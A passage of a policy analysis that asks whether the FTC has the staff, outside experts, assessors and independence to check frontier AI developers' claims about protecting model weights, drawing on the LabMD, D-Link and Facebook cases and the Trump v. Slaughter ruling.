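The agency would not necessarily hire more technologists. When it began recruiting again in September 2025, it advertised for attorneys, paralegals and statisticians. Explaining the new request to MLex (2026), Ferguson said he needed economists, paralegals and lawyers, and complained about the cost of storing and analysing terabytes of evidence. A statistician could help analyse a year of access logs, but might not know which logs were missing. Congress has also required the FTC to spend at least $10 million of its 2026 budget on a new law against posting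 intimate images without consent, so the agency has less for everything else than the table suggests.

The Division of Privacy and Identity Protection, whose lawyers handle security cases, lost a smaller share of its staff than the FTC average. It lost four of its 48 full-time employees, or about 8%, between mid-January and August 2025, according to Hughes (2025), in *FTC’s privacy division saw less reduction than average from Trump personnel cuts*. The FTC's budget tables list 71 posts for the division, a difference that may reflect vacancies or a share of staff who work elsewhere. The agency proposed cutting those posts to 63 in its 2026 request but went back to 71 in its 2027 request. On either count, the FTC seems to have kept most of its experience in bringing security cases. It is less clear that it kept the people who would explain the technology to those lawyers.

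The departures could also make investigations harder. An investigation of weight security would bring sensitive documents into the FTC's own computers, including descriptions of a developer's defences and their known weaknesses. A separate office protects those computers, and in 2025 it lost its deputy chief information security officer and several other senior people. Gould also reports a surge in suspected leaks of confidential information in 2024 and early 2025. It had subsided by the spring, and her office has announced an audit of the controls. The FTC says it has kept its systems stable by spreading the work and training staff to cover for one another, and has tightened the way employees log in. A developer could still reasonably argue that a full description of its defences would be safer if it never left the company's offices. FTC technologists could reduce the risk by reading the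 most sensitive documents there, but that would take more of their time.

### How small is the office?

A frontier developer's security team is far larger than the FTC's technologist staff. As a rough guide, Anthropic's figure for May 2025 was 5.2% of employees in security and related roles. At that share, a company would need fewer than 500 employees to have as many security staff as the FTC planned to have technologists of every kind, including designers and researchers, and frontier developers are much bigger than that.

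The comparison is somewhat unfair to the FTC. Checking whether one public statement about a developer's defences was true takes fewer people than building those defences, running them day and night, and dealing with every alarm. Auditors are nearly always outnumbered by the people they audit. The difference in staffing matters most when the company answers a demand with a mass of technical material, since its staff can write explanations faster than a few investigators can check them.

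Other regulators also have technologists. In a 2023 post, Nguyen points to similar efforts in Britain, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands, but gives no staff numbers that would show whether the FTC's team is comparatively small. Meyer believes around 20 US state attorneys general now have some technical staff, counting investigators who happen to have a technical background. She thinks the states' capacity is growing while the federal agencies' capacity is under strain.

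The FTC is also at a disadvantage in hiring. It tells Congress that the law does not let it use the pay scales of other financial and consumer regulators, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. It also blames pay for its staff satisfaction scores, which are slightly below those of other mid-sized agencies. An engineer who can judge the security of model weights could instead work for an AI company, presumably for several times the salary.

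### Which security skills does the staff include?

The technologists' job titles matter more than their number, because a user interface designer and a penetration tester both count as technologists. On the Office of Technology's web page, the FTC claims expertise in security and software engineering, data science, AI, machine learning, user interface design, and social science. In a January 2025 list of the office's achievements, the FTC described the team as software and privacy engineers, user experience researchers, data scientists, investigative journalists and other experts. It did not mention security engineers, though they may be among the "other experts".

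The web page is weak evidence about today's staff. Part of it is in the future tense (the office "will facilitate the onboarding of technologists"), so the text may well date from the launch, before the departures. "Security engineering" is also a broad term. It covers designing login systems, reviewing code for flaws and breaking into networks to test them, which require different skills.

The table below compares the skills that a case about model weights could require with the FTC's own descriptions of the office and its work.

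| Skill | What the FTC mentions |
|---|---|
| Reading code, settings and access logs | Security and software engineers, data scientists |
| Judging login and access controls | Security engineers; work on phishing-resistant login |
| Understanding how AI models work | AI and machine learning specialists |
| Attacking well-defended networks | No specific mention |
| Securing chips and data centres | A public inquiry into cloud computing and an AI summit that covered hardware |
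| Knowing how state intelligence services operate | No specific mention |

In the January 2025 list, the FTC said it had improved its "hardware & infrastructure knowledge", citing a request for public comments on cloud computing, a panel of experts and a conference. These may have taught the staff a good deal about the industry, but they are poor preparation for deciding whether a particular server could leak a file.

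The FTC may have skills that its public descriptions don't mention. It might, for example, employ a former intelligence officer and prefer not to advertise it. Its technologists have also shown that they can refute technical claims. In staff posts, they explained why hashing, which replaces a name or phone number with a scrambled code, does not make data anonymous, and why "data clean rooms", which are marketed as protecting privacy, often don't. Many lawyers would have believed the companies' claims, but the staff could refute them from general knowledge of how the methods work. By contrast, whether a company can keep out a state-level attacker depends on the details of its own systems and on what the attacker can do.

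The FTC probably has the skills to judge control and process claims, if the right people have stayed. The skills in the upper half of the table include most of what an investigator would need to test whether two people really approve each request for the weights. Testing a claim to stop state-level attackers would take the skills in the lower half, and there is no public sign that the FTC has them.

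### Would a few good experts be enough?

A defender of the agency could fairly say that it needs few technologists, because it only has to investigate a few claims by a few developers, not inspect every AI company. Perhaps four people would be enough: a cloud security engineer, an experienced attacker, a data scientist and someone who knows hardware. Meyer's story about the web page supports this view, because one person with an ordinary browser corrected a whole team of lawyers, and the failings alleged in the GoDaddy case were basic enough for one competent engineer to recognise. The agency can also hire outside experts for a particular case, if somebody on the staff knows whom to ask.

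This argument is right about the size of a case team. One good penetration tester would be more useful than a hundred web designers, and it would be unreasonable to fault the FTC for having a smaller staff than an AI developer.

But those four people would have other work. The Office of Technology serves both the consumer protection and the competition sides of the agency, advises on policy, and answers questions about bills in Congress. The FTC's stated priorities for 2027 include children's safety online, robocalls, scams and the new law on intimate images, and each needs people who understand software. Securing AI models is not one of the stated priorities. If the agency looked into two developers at once, as it began to do in 2026, the same few specialists would have to read both sets of evidence.

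A very small team is also vulnerable to a single departure. If only one person at the FTC can judge a red-team report and that person resigns during an investigation, nobody left can tell whether the testers avoided the difficult tests. The lawyers may not realise what they have lost. The problem grows after a settlement, because a consent order can run for 20 years and somebody has to read the assessor's reports throughout. The office had three heads in one year and lost an unknown number of its staff, so the person who understood the case may be gone by the first report, and is more likely to be gone by later ones.

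So the "few good experts" reply holds only if the FTC has the right experts and can keep them, and outsiders currently cannot check either. The agency could largely fix this by publishing how many technologists it employs and what each was hired to do, which would reveal nothing about its investigations. It already publishes its planned spending on consumer and business education, to the nearest thousand dollars, and how many staff will do that work.

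## Can outside experts and assessors make up for a small staff?

An agency can often get expertise it lacks from outsiders. The FTC hires expert witnesses, takes evidence from private security firms, and makes companies under consent orders pay independent assessors. It can also question a company's own engineers under oath. These people know things that a handful of technologists can't, but someone on the FTC's staff still has to judge whether what they supply is any good, and nobody did so in time in the agency's case against LabMD, a medical laboratory.

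### Hired experts

A good outside expert has spent years attacking or defending large systems and can explain them to a judge. The FTC relied on one in its case against LabMD, a laboratory it accused of poor security. LabMD's *Appellant's Request for Judicial Notice* (2014) says that when the company's lawyers questioned an FTC official named Kaufman, he referred them to an expert, Hill, whose report would explain why the laboratory's practices weren't reasonable. Relying on an expert this way is ordinary in a technical lawsuit, but an expert hired after the complaint comes too late to shape the investigation.

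Experts are also expensive, and the FTC struggles to predict what they will cost. Its inspector general's office has listed expert costs among the agency's management challenges since 2018 and has audited the spending twice. Gould attributes the unpredictability to swings in merger activity, the growing complexity of cases, and companies' varying willingness to settle. A frontier developer can afford to fight for years, so an expert in its case could cost the agency far more than one in a case that settles within months.

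The FTC has brought these costs under better control. Case teams must now draw up budgets and explain why an in-house expert won't do before hiring an outside one. The agency also checks experts' bills more closely and requires competing bids. Its Bureau of Competition used in-house experts in 18 cases between 2022 and 2025. Most of them were presumably economists, since that bureau handles mergers and monopolies and the FTC has a whole bureau of economists to draw on. The FTC has no comparable supply of people who have broken into well-defended networks, so using in-house experts would save little in a case about model weights.

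The agency also won a $14.6 million grant from the federal Technology Modernization Fund to build a data analysis system. The system could help investigators search a developer's emails and access logs much faster, but it would not show whether the developer's red team was any good.

Conflicts of interest may be a bigger obstacle than money. People who understand attacks by foreign intelligence services tend to work for governments, for AI companies, or for security firms that want AI companies as customers. A developer's lawyers would ask about those ties in court, and the FTC should ask about them before it hires anyone.

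### LabMD and Tiversa

The LabMD case began with a security firm that had something to sell. *LABMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), Judge Tjoflat's opinion for the appeals court, recounts that in about 2005 somebody installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the computer of LabMD's billing manager, against company policy. The manager had set her documents folder to be shared. The folder came to hold a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and test codes of 9,300 people, and anyone on a network with millions of users could download the file.

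The security firm Tiversa did so in February 2008. It then offered LabMD its services, falsely saying that it kept seeing other people search for the file and download it. The administrative judge who later heard the case called this claim Tiversa's "usual sales pitch". LabMD declined the offer and removed LimeWire.

In 2009, Tiversa arranged for the FTC to get the file. The agency wanted the firm's information about companies' security, but Tiversa was discussing a possible sale of its business and did not want a formal demand in its own name. So it created an entity called The Privacy Institute, and the FTC addressed its civil investigative demand to that entity. An investigator might have asked why a source needed this arrangement and whether it had made others.

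The file really had been exposed, but the evidence that it had spread was fabricated. Richard Wallace, a former Tiversa employee, invoked his right against self-incrimination in June 2014. After receiving immunity, he testified that he had manufactured evidence for Tiversa, the lawyer Wagner (2015) reports. According to the law firm ZwillGen (2015), Wallace said Tiversa's chief executive had told him to alter Tiversa's data to make it look as if the file had turned up at four internet addresses, some of them belonging to known identity thieves. He also fabricated a list of the addresses, which the FTC's lawyers put into evidence. He said Tiversa had reported LabMD to the agency in retaliation for the lost sale.

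The FTC had some warning. Commissioner Rosch dissented in 2012 when the Commission refused to limit or cancel its demand to LabMD, and ZwillGen calls his dissent "especially prescient". In July 2014, the chairman of the House oversight committee wrote that the agency seemed to have acted on Tiversa's information without verifying it. LabMD (2014) quoted his letter when it asked for sanctions against the FTC's lawyers.

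A competent technologist could have tried to verify the list by asking for the original download records and checking whether the four addresses were in use on the dates given. These checks might not have exposed the forgery, because Wallace said he had also tampered with the underlying data. But they would have forced Tiversa to produce a much more elaborate forgery.

In November 2015, the administrative judge, Michael Chappell, dismissed the case. By the FTC's account of his decision, he found the evidence from Tiversa and its chief executive "unreliable" and "not credible", and believed the former employee instead. He ruled that the agency's lawyers had proved only that harm was possible, not that it was likely. According to *FTC v. LabMD*, a blogger's account of the decision (Dissent, 2015), it was the first data security case the FTC had lost.

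The commissioners reversed him 3-0 in July 2016. They held that he had applied the wrong legal standard, and the failings they listed did not depend on Tiversa's list of addresses. The FTC said LabMD had no system for detecting intruders, did not monitor the traffic crossing its firewalls, gave its employees almost no security training and never deleted any patient data. LabMD had also left the file exposed for 11 months. If those findings were right, the FTC had a reasonable case about basic security and had weakened it by accepting evidence it didn't need.

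The appeals court vacated the Commission's order in 2018 because it required LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security program but did not prohibit any specific practice. The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's security had been unfair to consumers, without deciding the question.

To show why a court couldn't enforce this, Tjoflat imagined a hearing at which the FTC complains that LabMD hasn't adopted some measure, "x". LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program doesn't need x, and the FTC's expert disagrees. The experts are equally qualified, and the judge can't tell from the order which of them is right, so the FTC loses.

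Suppose a consent order required a developer to maintain "reasonable protection against foreign intelligence services" for its model weights. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about what would stop such attackers, so each side could find a distinguished witness, and paying for a better one would not help the FTC. An order that required a second person to approve every request for the weights would avoid this problem, because a judge could check the logs to see whether the developer had complied.

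The FTC has since made its orders more specific, but Milch and Bieler (2020), in *A New Decade and New Cybersecurity Orders at the FTC*, doubt that it has gone far enough. They note that the agency's 2019 orders nearly dropped the word "reasonable" from the security duties and instead listed what a company must do "at a minimum". If the FTC later demanded something beyond the list, they argue, the dispute between experts would start again. They also note that LabMD won its attorneys' fees because the FTC's position in the litigation had not been "substantially justified".

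According to the privacy law blog TeachPrivacy, the FTC had many chances to drop this weak case. Better technologists might have warned the agency about Tiversa's evidence, but they could not have made it act on the warning. LabMD had stopped operating by the time the appeals court ruled, nine years after the FTC received the file.

### D-Link

LabMD was an unfairness case. The FTC's case against D-Link Systems, a maker of routers and internet-connected cameras, also concerned what the company had told its customers, so it is closer to a dispute over a frontier developer's security claims.

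D-Link had advertised "advanced network security", but the FTC alleged in a 2017 complaint that the company's camera software had a username and password that were both "guest" and could not be changed, and that its mobile app stored customers' login details in readable text. The agency would not need an expensive expert witness to show that such a password is easy to guess.

D-Link contested the FTC's six claims, and the court let three go forward, including the claims that D-Link had misrepresented its security, according to National Law Review's *FTC and D-Link Settle Data Security Dispute*. The court dismissed the unfairness claim because the agency had not alleged that any consumer had actually been harmed. That supports the view that deception is a better legal theory than unfairness for cases about model weights.

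The FTC and D-Link settled in July 2019 after more than two years in court, so no court decided whether the claim of "advanced network security" was false or deceptive. D-Link Systems (2019) stressed that it had paid nothing, that nobody had found it liable, and that, unlike orders against similar companies, the order did not restrict what it could say about its products.

The settlement did have one useful provision, which let D-Link satisfy the order's main requirement by having its assessor certify that it met an international standard for developing secure products. This allowed the FTC to rely on the judgment of the engineers who wrote the standard, which is cheaper than hiring experts to argue about what is reasonable. The FTC could take the same approach to securing model weights once the industry has a standard that security specialists trust. But the SL5 Task Force's standard is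 only months old, and no court or regulator has tested it.

### Who checks the company after a settlement?

Independent assessors start work only after the FTC has settled a case, so they can't help its small staff decide whether the original claim was true. But they can spare the agency years of monitoring that would otherwise fall to the same few technologists.

The company being assessed picks and pays the assessor. In a 2011 settlement with the FTC, Facebook agreed to get an outside assessment of its privacy program every two years, and it chose the accounting firm PwC. The Daily Herald reported that FTC leaders and veterans acknowledged that such arrangements create potential conflicts of interest. William Kovacic, a former Republican commissioner, told the paper that the country had been trying to do the job "on the cheap".

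Gray (2018) recalls in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* that Jim Kohm, the FTC's head of enforcement, had predicted tougher audits that would take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Kohm also said he did not want an auditor who would just "rubber stamp" a company's procedures. Gray, who had worked at the FTC, read the public versions of the reports on Google and Facebook and called them "woefully inadequate".

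Gray's main complaint was that the assessments rested on management's own statements. Both companies chose a type of review called an attestation, in which management asserts that the company has a suitable program and the assessor looks for evidence that the program exists. Google's assessor checked seven general points, including whether the company had a written privacy program and whether some employees worked on it. Gray quotes a security expert who compared a similar kind of certification to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar and the judges confirm that she cleared it, but nobody else knows how high it was.

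Gray also quotes an expert who uses passwords to explain the difference between an assessment and an audit. An assessor checks whether the company has a policy against weak passwords, while an auditor tries to set one and sees whether the system rejects it. Similarly, an assessor of model weight security might confirm that a developer has a rule requiring two people to approve access, while an auditor would try to get access with only one approval.

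Robert Gellman, a privacy consultant, warned the FTC that an assessment can be "worthless" if the company being assessed has too much control over it, according to IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy*. In an abstract reproduced in *Hoofnagle on Assessing the FTC's Privacy Assessments*, the law professor Chris Hoofnagle writes that assessments are a lucrative and growing business and that many policymakers mistake them for formal audits.

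### The Facebook assessments

PwC concluded in its report for February 2015 to February 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness". EPIC (2018) pointed out when it obtained a redacted copy that PwC had written the report after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica harvested the personal data of 87 million Facebook users.

It is unclear how PwC missed this. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook's privacy practices found no problems* (2018), more than half of the 54 pages were completely blacked out, and the rest did not show whether Facebook had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica. Facebook may not have told PwC, or the criteria, which Facebook's management had written, may not have required PwC to look at what outside apps did with users' data. Either way, anyone who relied on PwC's verdict would have thought users' data was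 much safer than it was.

PwC passed Facebook in all three assessments. But the first, in 2013, carried a caveat about the access Facebook gave to device makers, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*. FTC staff did read the reports, and in June 2015 they asked Facebook how the second assessment had treated companies it had bought. Facebook and PwC both sent explanations.

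PwC changed its verdict in 2019. It found that Facebook had no adequate process for handling privacy incidents, including misuse of data by outsiders, and said it would have judged the controls ineffective if it had been able to finish the assessment. Journalists had already exposed the problem by then. The FTC had reopened its investigation more than a year earlier, in March 2018, and Congress had questioned Mark Zuckerberg, as The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* describes. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in July 2019.

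A similar failure involving model weights could last longer, because a foreign government that stole them would keep the theft secret. The assessor could go on reporting every two years that the controls were effective.

### Stricter rules for assessors

The FTC rewrote its rules for assessors in 2019. Smith (2020), who oversaw the changes as head of the Bureau of Consumer Protection, describes them in *New and improved FTC data security orders*. The Commission's 2016 order against LabMD shows what the rules were before.

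| | LabMD order, 2016 | Orders since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may do the work | Anyone with one of several general security certificates, or a similar person the FTC approves | Only an assessor the FTC approves, and re-approves every two years |
| What the conclusions rest on | Procedures generally accepted in the profession | Specific evidence, including independent sampling, interviews with employees and review of documents |
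| Access to the assessor's files | The company keeps the materials for three years and provides them on request | The assessor keeps the files and can't use certain legal privileges to withhold them from the FTC |
| Who answers for compliance | The company, in written reports | A senior officer, who must certify compliance every year |

These changes deal with most of Gray's complaints, and some evidence suggests they work. According to Protti's *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021), Facebook's new order requires the assessor to identify gaps in the privacy program and to report to the FTC, the Justice Department and a committee of Facebook's board. The first report found gaps and weaknesses, according to the title of MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*, whereas PwC's reports from 2013 to 2017 had passed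 the company. But an assessor who starts work just after a $5 billion settlement has strong reason to be strict, so the harder test is whether reports are still critical ten years later.

The company still chooses which assessor to propose and still pays for the work. An assessor that wants the next contract has a reason to write a favorable report, though it now has to satisfy the FTC too. The FTC can only "assess the assessor", as its business blog put it, if someone at the agency can tell good testing from bad.

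### Is anyone qualified to test defences against a state?

The certificates in the LabMD order cover general knowledge of information security and auditing. A person could hold all of them without having attacked a well-defended network. They were probably enough for assessing a medical laboratory that had overlooked a file-sharing program, but they would fall far short for testing defences against state-level attackers. For that work, RAND wants people who have dealt with intelligence agencies.

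Some private firms employ such people. A strong team could find weaknesses that the developer had missed, which would be very useful. If it found nothing, the result would be harder to interpret, because a test that lasts a few months and stays within the law can't reproduce what a foreign service might do over several years, such as bribing an engineer, threatening an employee's relatives abroad or tampering with a chip before delivery. The testers also can't try secret techniques they have never heard of. So an honest assessor could certify that the weights had survived a demanding test, but not that they were safe from every state.

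A specialist firm that tests the defences of frontier developers may also have only five or six customers who can pay for the work, so losing one would hurt. A big accounting firm could drop a difficult client more easily, but it probably knows less about espionage. The evaluators who already work with these companies aren't an obvious alternative, since they mostly study what models can do, and one of them, METR, is a subject of the FTC's 2026 investigation. Government testers would have fewer commercial ties, but another agency would have to agree to lend them.

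### What insiders can reveal

The most valuable witness in the LabMD case was Wallace, who could explain the fabricated list of addresses because he had made it. He was neither an expert nor an assessor. Without his testimony, the list would have looked much like any other exhibit.

Employees of a frontier developer know many things that no document records. The approval logs might show that two employees approved every request for the weights, but an engineer could explain that the second one always clicks "approve" without reading the request. A monitoring system might look excellent in a diagram, but the night shift may have muted its alarms because they went off every ten minutes.

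Insiders can also save a small staff a lot of time. A whistleblower can name the backup server, the date of the incident and the manager who wrote the email. The FTC can then demand exactly those records, which is work a lawyer can do. Of all the substitutes, insiders come closest to solving the problem of knowing what is missing.

When nobody volunteers, the FTC can get some of the same information by compelling testimony. Under a civil investigative demand, staff can question the engineers who run a system as well as the executives who make promises about it. Since the 2019 changes, companies under an order must also have a senior officer certify compliance. Corporate Compliance Insights' *You Settled With FTC; Now Comes Consent Decree*, a recent guide for companies, says these officers sign under penalty of perjury. That risk gives officers good reason to ask the engineers hard questions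 before signing.

But witnesses can withhold information. Wallace refused to testify until he had immunity, because the truth incriminated him, and an engineer who had hidden a break-in might do the same. Other witnesses answer honestly but narrowly, and a lawyer who doesn't understand the system may not notice what they leave out. Whistleblowers can be mistaken or hold a grudge, and most have seen only part of the company's defences. None of them can say what a foreign intelligence service is able to do, or whether one has already got in unnoticed.

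The FTC could make it easier for insiders to come forward. Gray proposed in 2018 that the agency identify and support people who report violations, and that it reward companies for reporting their own. A tip costs the agency much less than a year of expert fees.

### A file worth stealing

To judge a strong security claim, the FTC would need red-team reports and records of unfixed weaknesses in the developer's security, which would also be very useful to a foreign intelligence service. If the FTC's network were easier to break into than the developer's, the investigation could help someone steal the model's weights.

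Outside help makes this worse by giving more firms information about a company's defences. An expert witness and the expert's analysts need copies of the file, and an assessor writes a new description of the same defences every two years. Each of these firms has its own computers and employees, and an attacker would need to breach only the least secure one.

The FTC has had trouble protecting nonpublic information, and suspected leaks have surged several times in the past 15 years. Gould put the issue on her watch list, which is for problems that need continued attention but aren't yet among the agency's most serious. After a review in 2021, her office recommended that the FTC encrypt messages, protect the most sensitive documents with passwords and limit how widely staff share sensitive files. The agency tightened its rules and trained its staff, but suspected leaks surged again starting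 in 2024.

Leaks to journalists don't prove that the FTC is vulnerable to theft by spies. Its loss of cybersecurity staff in 2025 is more relevant. Those who left included the official in charge of auditing its information systems and the deputy chief information security officer, who was also acting manager of the agency's system security program. The FTC also relies on cybersecurity services that it shares with other federal agencies. Funding for some of those services has fallen, though the FTC says they remain stable. But the FTC's network wasn't designed to keep out the world's best intelligence services, and even Anthropic says it can't keep them out of its own.

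The Freedom of Information Act and the FTC Act let the FTC withhold confidential business information from people who ask for it. The agency's defenders can point to this protection and to its routine handling of trade secrets. Facebook relied on both laws when FTC staff asked about its second assessment, marking its answers as confidential in a reply that the agency released to EPIC in 2018. But the laws don't stop hackers, and they make it harder for outsiders to check the FTC's work, as the blacked-out pages of PwC's report show.

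It would be better for FTC staff and their experts to read the most dangerous material at the developer's offices, on the developer's machines, and take away only notes that both sides have checked for sensitive details. Companies under consent orders also usually keep their later assessments themselves, which is bad for oversight but keeps the agency from building up a 20-year archive of their weaknesses.

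On-site review also has drawbacks. The developer controls the room and can see which documents the investigators read. The investigators can't easily show a puzzling diagram to a colleague in Washington, and if the developer later alters or loses a document, the FTC has no copy. The FTC could ask the developer to preserve sealed copies, with a digital fingerprint of each file so that any later change could be detected.

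The agency can also copy less by collecting only what it needs to prove its case. To show that a developer broke its promise of two-person approval, it needs the record of one request that a single employee approved, but not instructions for bypassing the rule again. Limiting what it copies is much harder when the claim is that the weights are safe from state-level attackers. To test that claim, someone has to map every route by which the weights could leave the company, and that map would help a thief steal them.

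## How did the president gain control of the Commission?

The FTC's lawyers, technologists and hired experts can only recommend a case. The commissioners vote on whether to accuse a company, settle with it or leave it alone, so the president's power to fire them matters. For most of the agency's history, the law let the president fire commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", but since June 29, 2026, he has been able to fire them for any reason.

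### Roosevelt and Commissioner Humphrey

Congress wrote that limit into the 1914 law that created the FTC, and President Franklin Roosevelt tested it in 1933. Chief Justice John Roberts recounts this history in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruling that removed the limit.

William Humphrey, a former Republican congressman who joined the Commission in 1925, was hardly a neutral expert. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing separately in the 2026 case, attributed his appointment mainly to party loyalty, perhaps helped by his ties to lumber companies that an FTC investigation had embarrassed. Humphrey publicly called the agency he helped run "an instrument of oppression". Roosevelt wanted someone friendlier to the New Deal, his program of economic reform, and asked him to resign. When Humphrey refused, Roosevelt fired him in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards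 and his executor sued for the unpaid salary, so the case is called *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt in 1935. Nine years earlier, in *Myers v. United States*, it had held that a president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent, in an opinion broad enough to cover most officials he appoints. Justice George Sutherland avoided applying *Myers* by treating the FTC as a different kind of agency. He reasoned that it helped the legislature when it investigated and reported for Congress, and helped the judiciary when it recommended remedies to a court. He called this work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" and concluded that a commissioner exercised "no part of the executive power", so Congress could limit the president's power to fire commissioners.

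Sutherland also gave a practical reason, which is more relevant to whether people should believe the FTC's findings. He wrote that the Commission had to act "with entire impartiality", and that nobody can count on an official to resist someone who can fire him at any time.

Congress used the same design for dozens of other agencies, starting within weeks, when the House added removal protection to the bill for the National Labor Relations Board. But in 1988 the Court retreated from Sutherland's description of the FTC, conceding in a footnote to *Morrison v. Olson* that the agency's 1935 powers would now count as executive "at least to some degree". In 2020, in *Seila Law*, it struck down removal protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It left commissioners' protection in place, and Chief Justice Roberts suggested that Congress could solve the bureau's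 problem by turning it into a commission.

### The firings of March 2025

When President Trump began his second term in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. The president can choose the chair from the sitting commissioners, and on his first day Trump picked Andrew Ferguson, a Republican. Lina Khan, the previous chair, resigned a few weeks later, as former chairs usually do, which left two Democrats and two Republicans on the Commission.

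In March, Trump fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He had nominated Slaughter in 2018, and the Senate had confirmed her unanimously. In his message to them, he said their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and cited his authority under Article II of the Constitution, which deals with the president. He did not allege neglect or misconduct. His nominee for Khan's seat was already awaiting a Senate vote that would give the Republicans a majority. The firings therefore did little to give his party control of the Commission's votes, but they removed everyone on the Commission who was likely to object.

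Slaughter and Bedoya sued. Bedoya then formally resigned, and the district court dismissed his claims as moot. Slaughter won in July 2025, when the court held that *Humphrey's Executor* decided the case and ordered officials not to interfere with her work. On September 2, a divided appeals court refused to suspend that order. It wrote that the government had "no prospect of success", given a Supreme Court precedent about the same agency and the same law.

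But the Supreme Court had already hinted that it would not follow the precedent. Earlier in 2025, it had let Trump's removal of a National Labor Relations Board member stand for the time being because it thought the board probably exercised "considerable executive power", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Roberts paused Slaughter's reinstatement in September, according to the ABA Journal. On September 22, the Supreme Court suspended the district court's ruling and took the case before the appeals court had decided it (*Trump v. Slaughter*, 2025). The Court voted 6-3, and the majority gave no explanation, according to Dwyer's *Supreme Court allows Trump firing of FTC commissioner* (2025).

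At the argument on December 8, 2025, Slaughter's side conceded that the president must be able to fire officials whose work is purely executive, and that the Constitution gives him the power to remove officials by default. That left Slaughter to argue that Congress could depart from the default when it had a reasonable basis. In its opinion, the Supreme Court called the reasonable-basis requirement "neither limiting nor much of a principle", since it might let Congress take over the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department in the same way.

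### Trump v. Slaughter, premise by premise

The Court ruled 6-3 for Trump on June 29, 2026. Roberts wrote the majority opinion, which Justice Clarence Thomas joined except for the part about which offices might be exempt. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote a dissent, which Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined. Roberts argued that the FTC exercises executive power and that the Constitution gives all such power to the president, along with the right to fire anyone who exercises it for him. He concluded that a law limiting this right is void.

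Roberts argued that the FTC's power is executive by listing what the agency does. It writes rules with the force of law, investigates companies, decides cases in its own hearings, and sues in federal court on behalf of the United States. One such suit led to a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in September 2025. Roberts wrote that an agency that carries out a law against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". By that test, everything the FTC did to GoDaddy, from the first demand for documents to the final order, was an executive act.

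Sotomayor replied that the FTC could already investigate, make rules and bring enforcement actions in 1935, so the agency had not changed in any way that mattered. The Court had known since at least 1988 that such powers were executive, and had left the commissioners' protection in place. If Congress had since given the agency too much power, she added, the Court could strike down the additions and keep the protection. Roberts pointed out that she never claimed the FTC exercises "no part of the executive power", as *Humphrey's Executor* had. His argument is stronger on this point, because suing a company for breaking the law is hard to describe as anything except enforcing it. Sotomayor's real objection is that Congress may protect some officials who enforce the law.

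The premise that the president must be able to fire such officials is much harder to prove, because the Constitution doesn't mention firing them. Roberts started from its first words about the president, which vest "the executive Power" in one person. He reasoned that the president needs assistants, because nobody can run a government alone, and can't be responsible for what they do if he can't fire them. Roberts also relied on a debate in 1789, when the first Congress was setting up departments. The House deleted a clause that let the president remove the secretary of foreign affairs, because it might suggest that Congress was granting the power, and substituted wording that assumed the president already had it. James Madison, who led the winning side, said that the legislature had "no right to diminish or modify" executive power.

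Sotomayor answered that the Constitution mentions only one way to remove officials, which is impeachment by Congress. The Constitutional Convention did not discuss removal. During the ratification debates, Alexander Hamilton told the public that the Senate would have to consent to removals as well as appointments. She argued that even the English king had less power than Roberts gave the president, since Parliament often restricted the king's right to dismiss officials. The House debate of 1789 was about whether the president needed the Senate's agreement to remove an official. The House decided that he did not, which leaves open whether Congress can limit his reasons for removal.

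Roberts called those two questions "one and the same" because, if the Constitution gives the president the removal power, Congress cannot limit it, just as it cannot limit his power to pardon. But that assumes the 1789 vote settled how far the removal power goes, which no version of the bill addressed. Sotomayor wrote that nearly every scholar who has studied the episode reads the vote her way, including some who broadly support the majority's view of the presidency. One of them is Saikrishna Prakash, whose later work Roberts cites. Madison's words support Roberts, though Madison also said that an official with partly judicial duties perhaps should not serve at the president's pleasure. The history is closer than Roberts suggests when he writes that "this is not a close case."

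From these premises, Roberts concluded that the removal limit was void and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, which he called "a result in search of a rationale". He also defended the outcome as good government, arguing that voters know whom to blame when one elected person is in charge. He added that agencies insulated from the president are still subject to politics because they tend to depend more on Congress.

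Sotomayor accepted that accountability is valuable but argued that the Constitution also protects stability and impartial administration. Presidents already chose the FTC's chair, influenced its budget and could dismiss a commissioner who neglected the job. She wrote that nobody could seriously doubt that the agency's priorities had shifted from one administration to the next. This supports her argument that the president always had influence. It also means that the FTC was less independent before 2025 than the word "independent" implies.

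She gave most weight to the fact that for about 90 years, with the Court's approval, Congress had given commissions broad powers on the understanding that presidents would not control them. Gorsuch voted with the majority but shared this concern. He asked whether Congress would have delegated so much power if it had known that the president would end up with it. Congress would have difficulty taking the power back, because a president could veto the bill and an override requires two-thirds of each house.

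Gorsuch wants the courts to reduce the agencies' powers, which could eventually affect security cases. Roberts described the ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices as a "startlingly abstract idea", and the law firm Gibson Dunn, in its summary of the case, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), expects more lawsuits based on the legal doctrines Gorsuch recommends. A frontier developer accused of deception could try those arguments too, though they would be more likely to succeed against a broad new rule than against a complaint about a specific false statement.

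### Why the Federal Reserve is different

The Court suggested that its reasoning might not apply to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Roberts wrote that some functions have traditionally been outside the executive branch, and that the Fed may be an example to the extent that it follows the First and Second Banks of the United States. Congress created those banks in 1791 and 1816. They influenced monetary policy, and no president fully controlled either.

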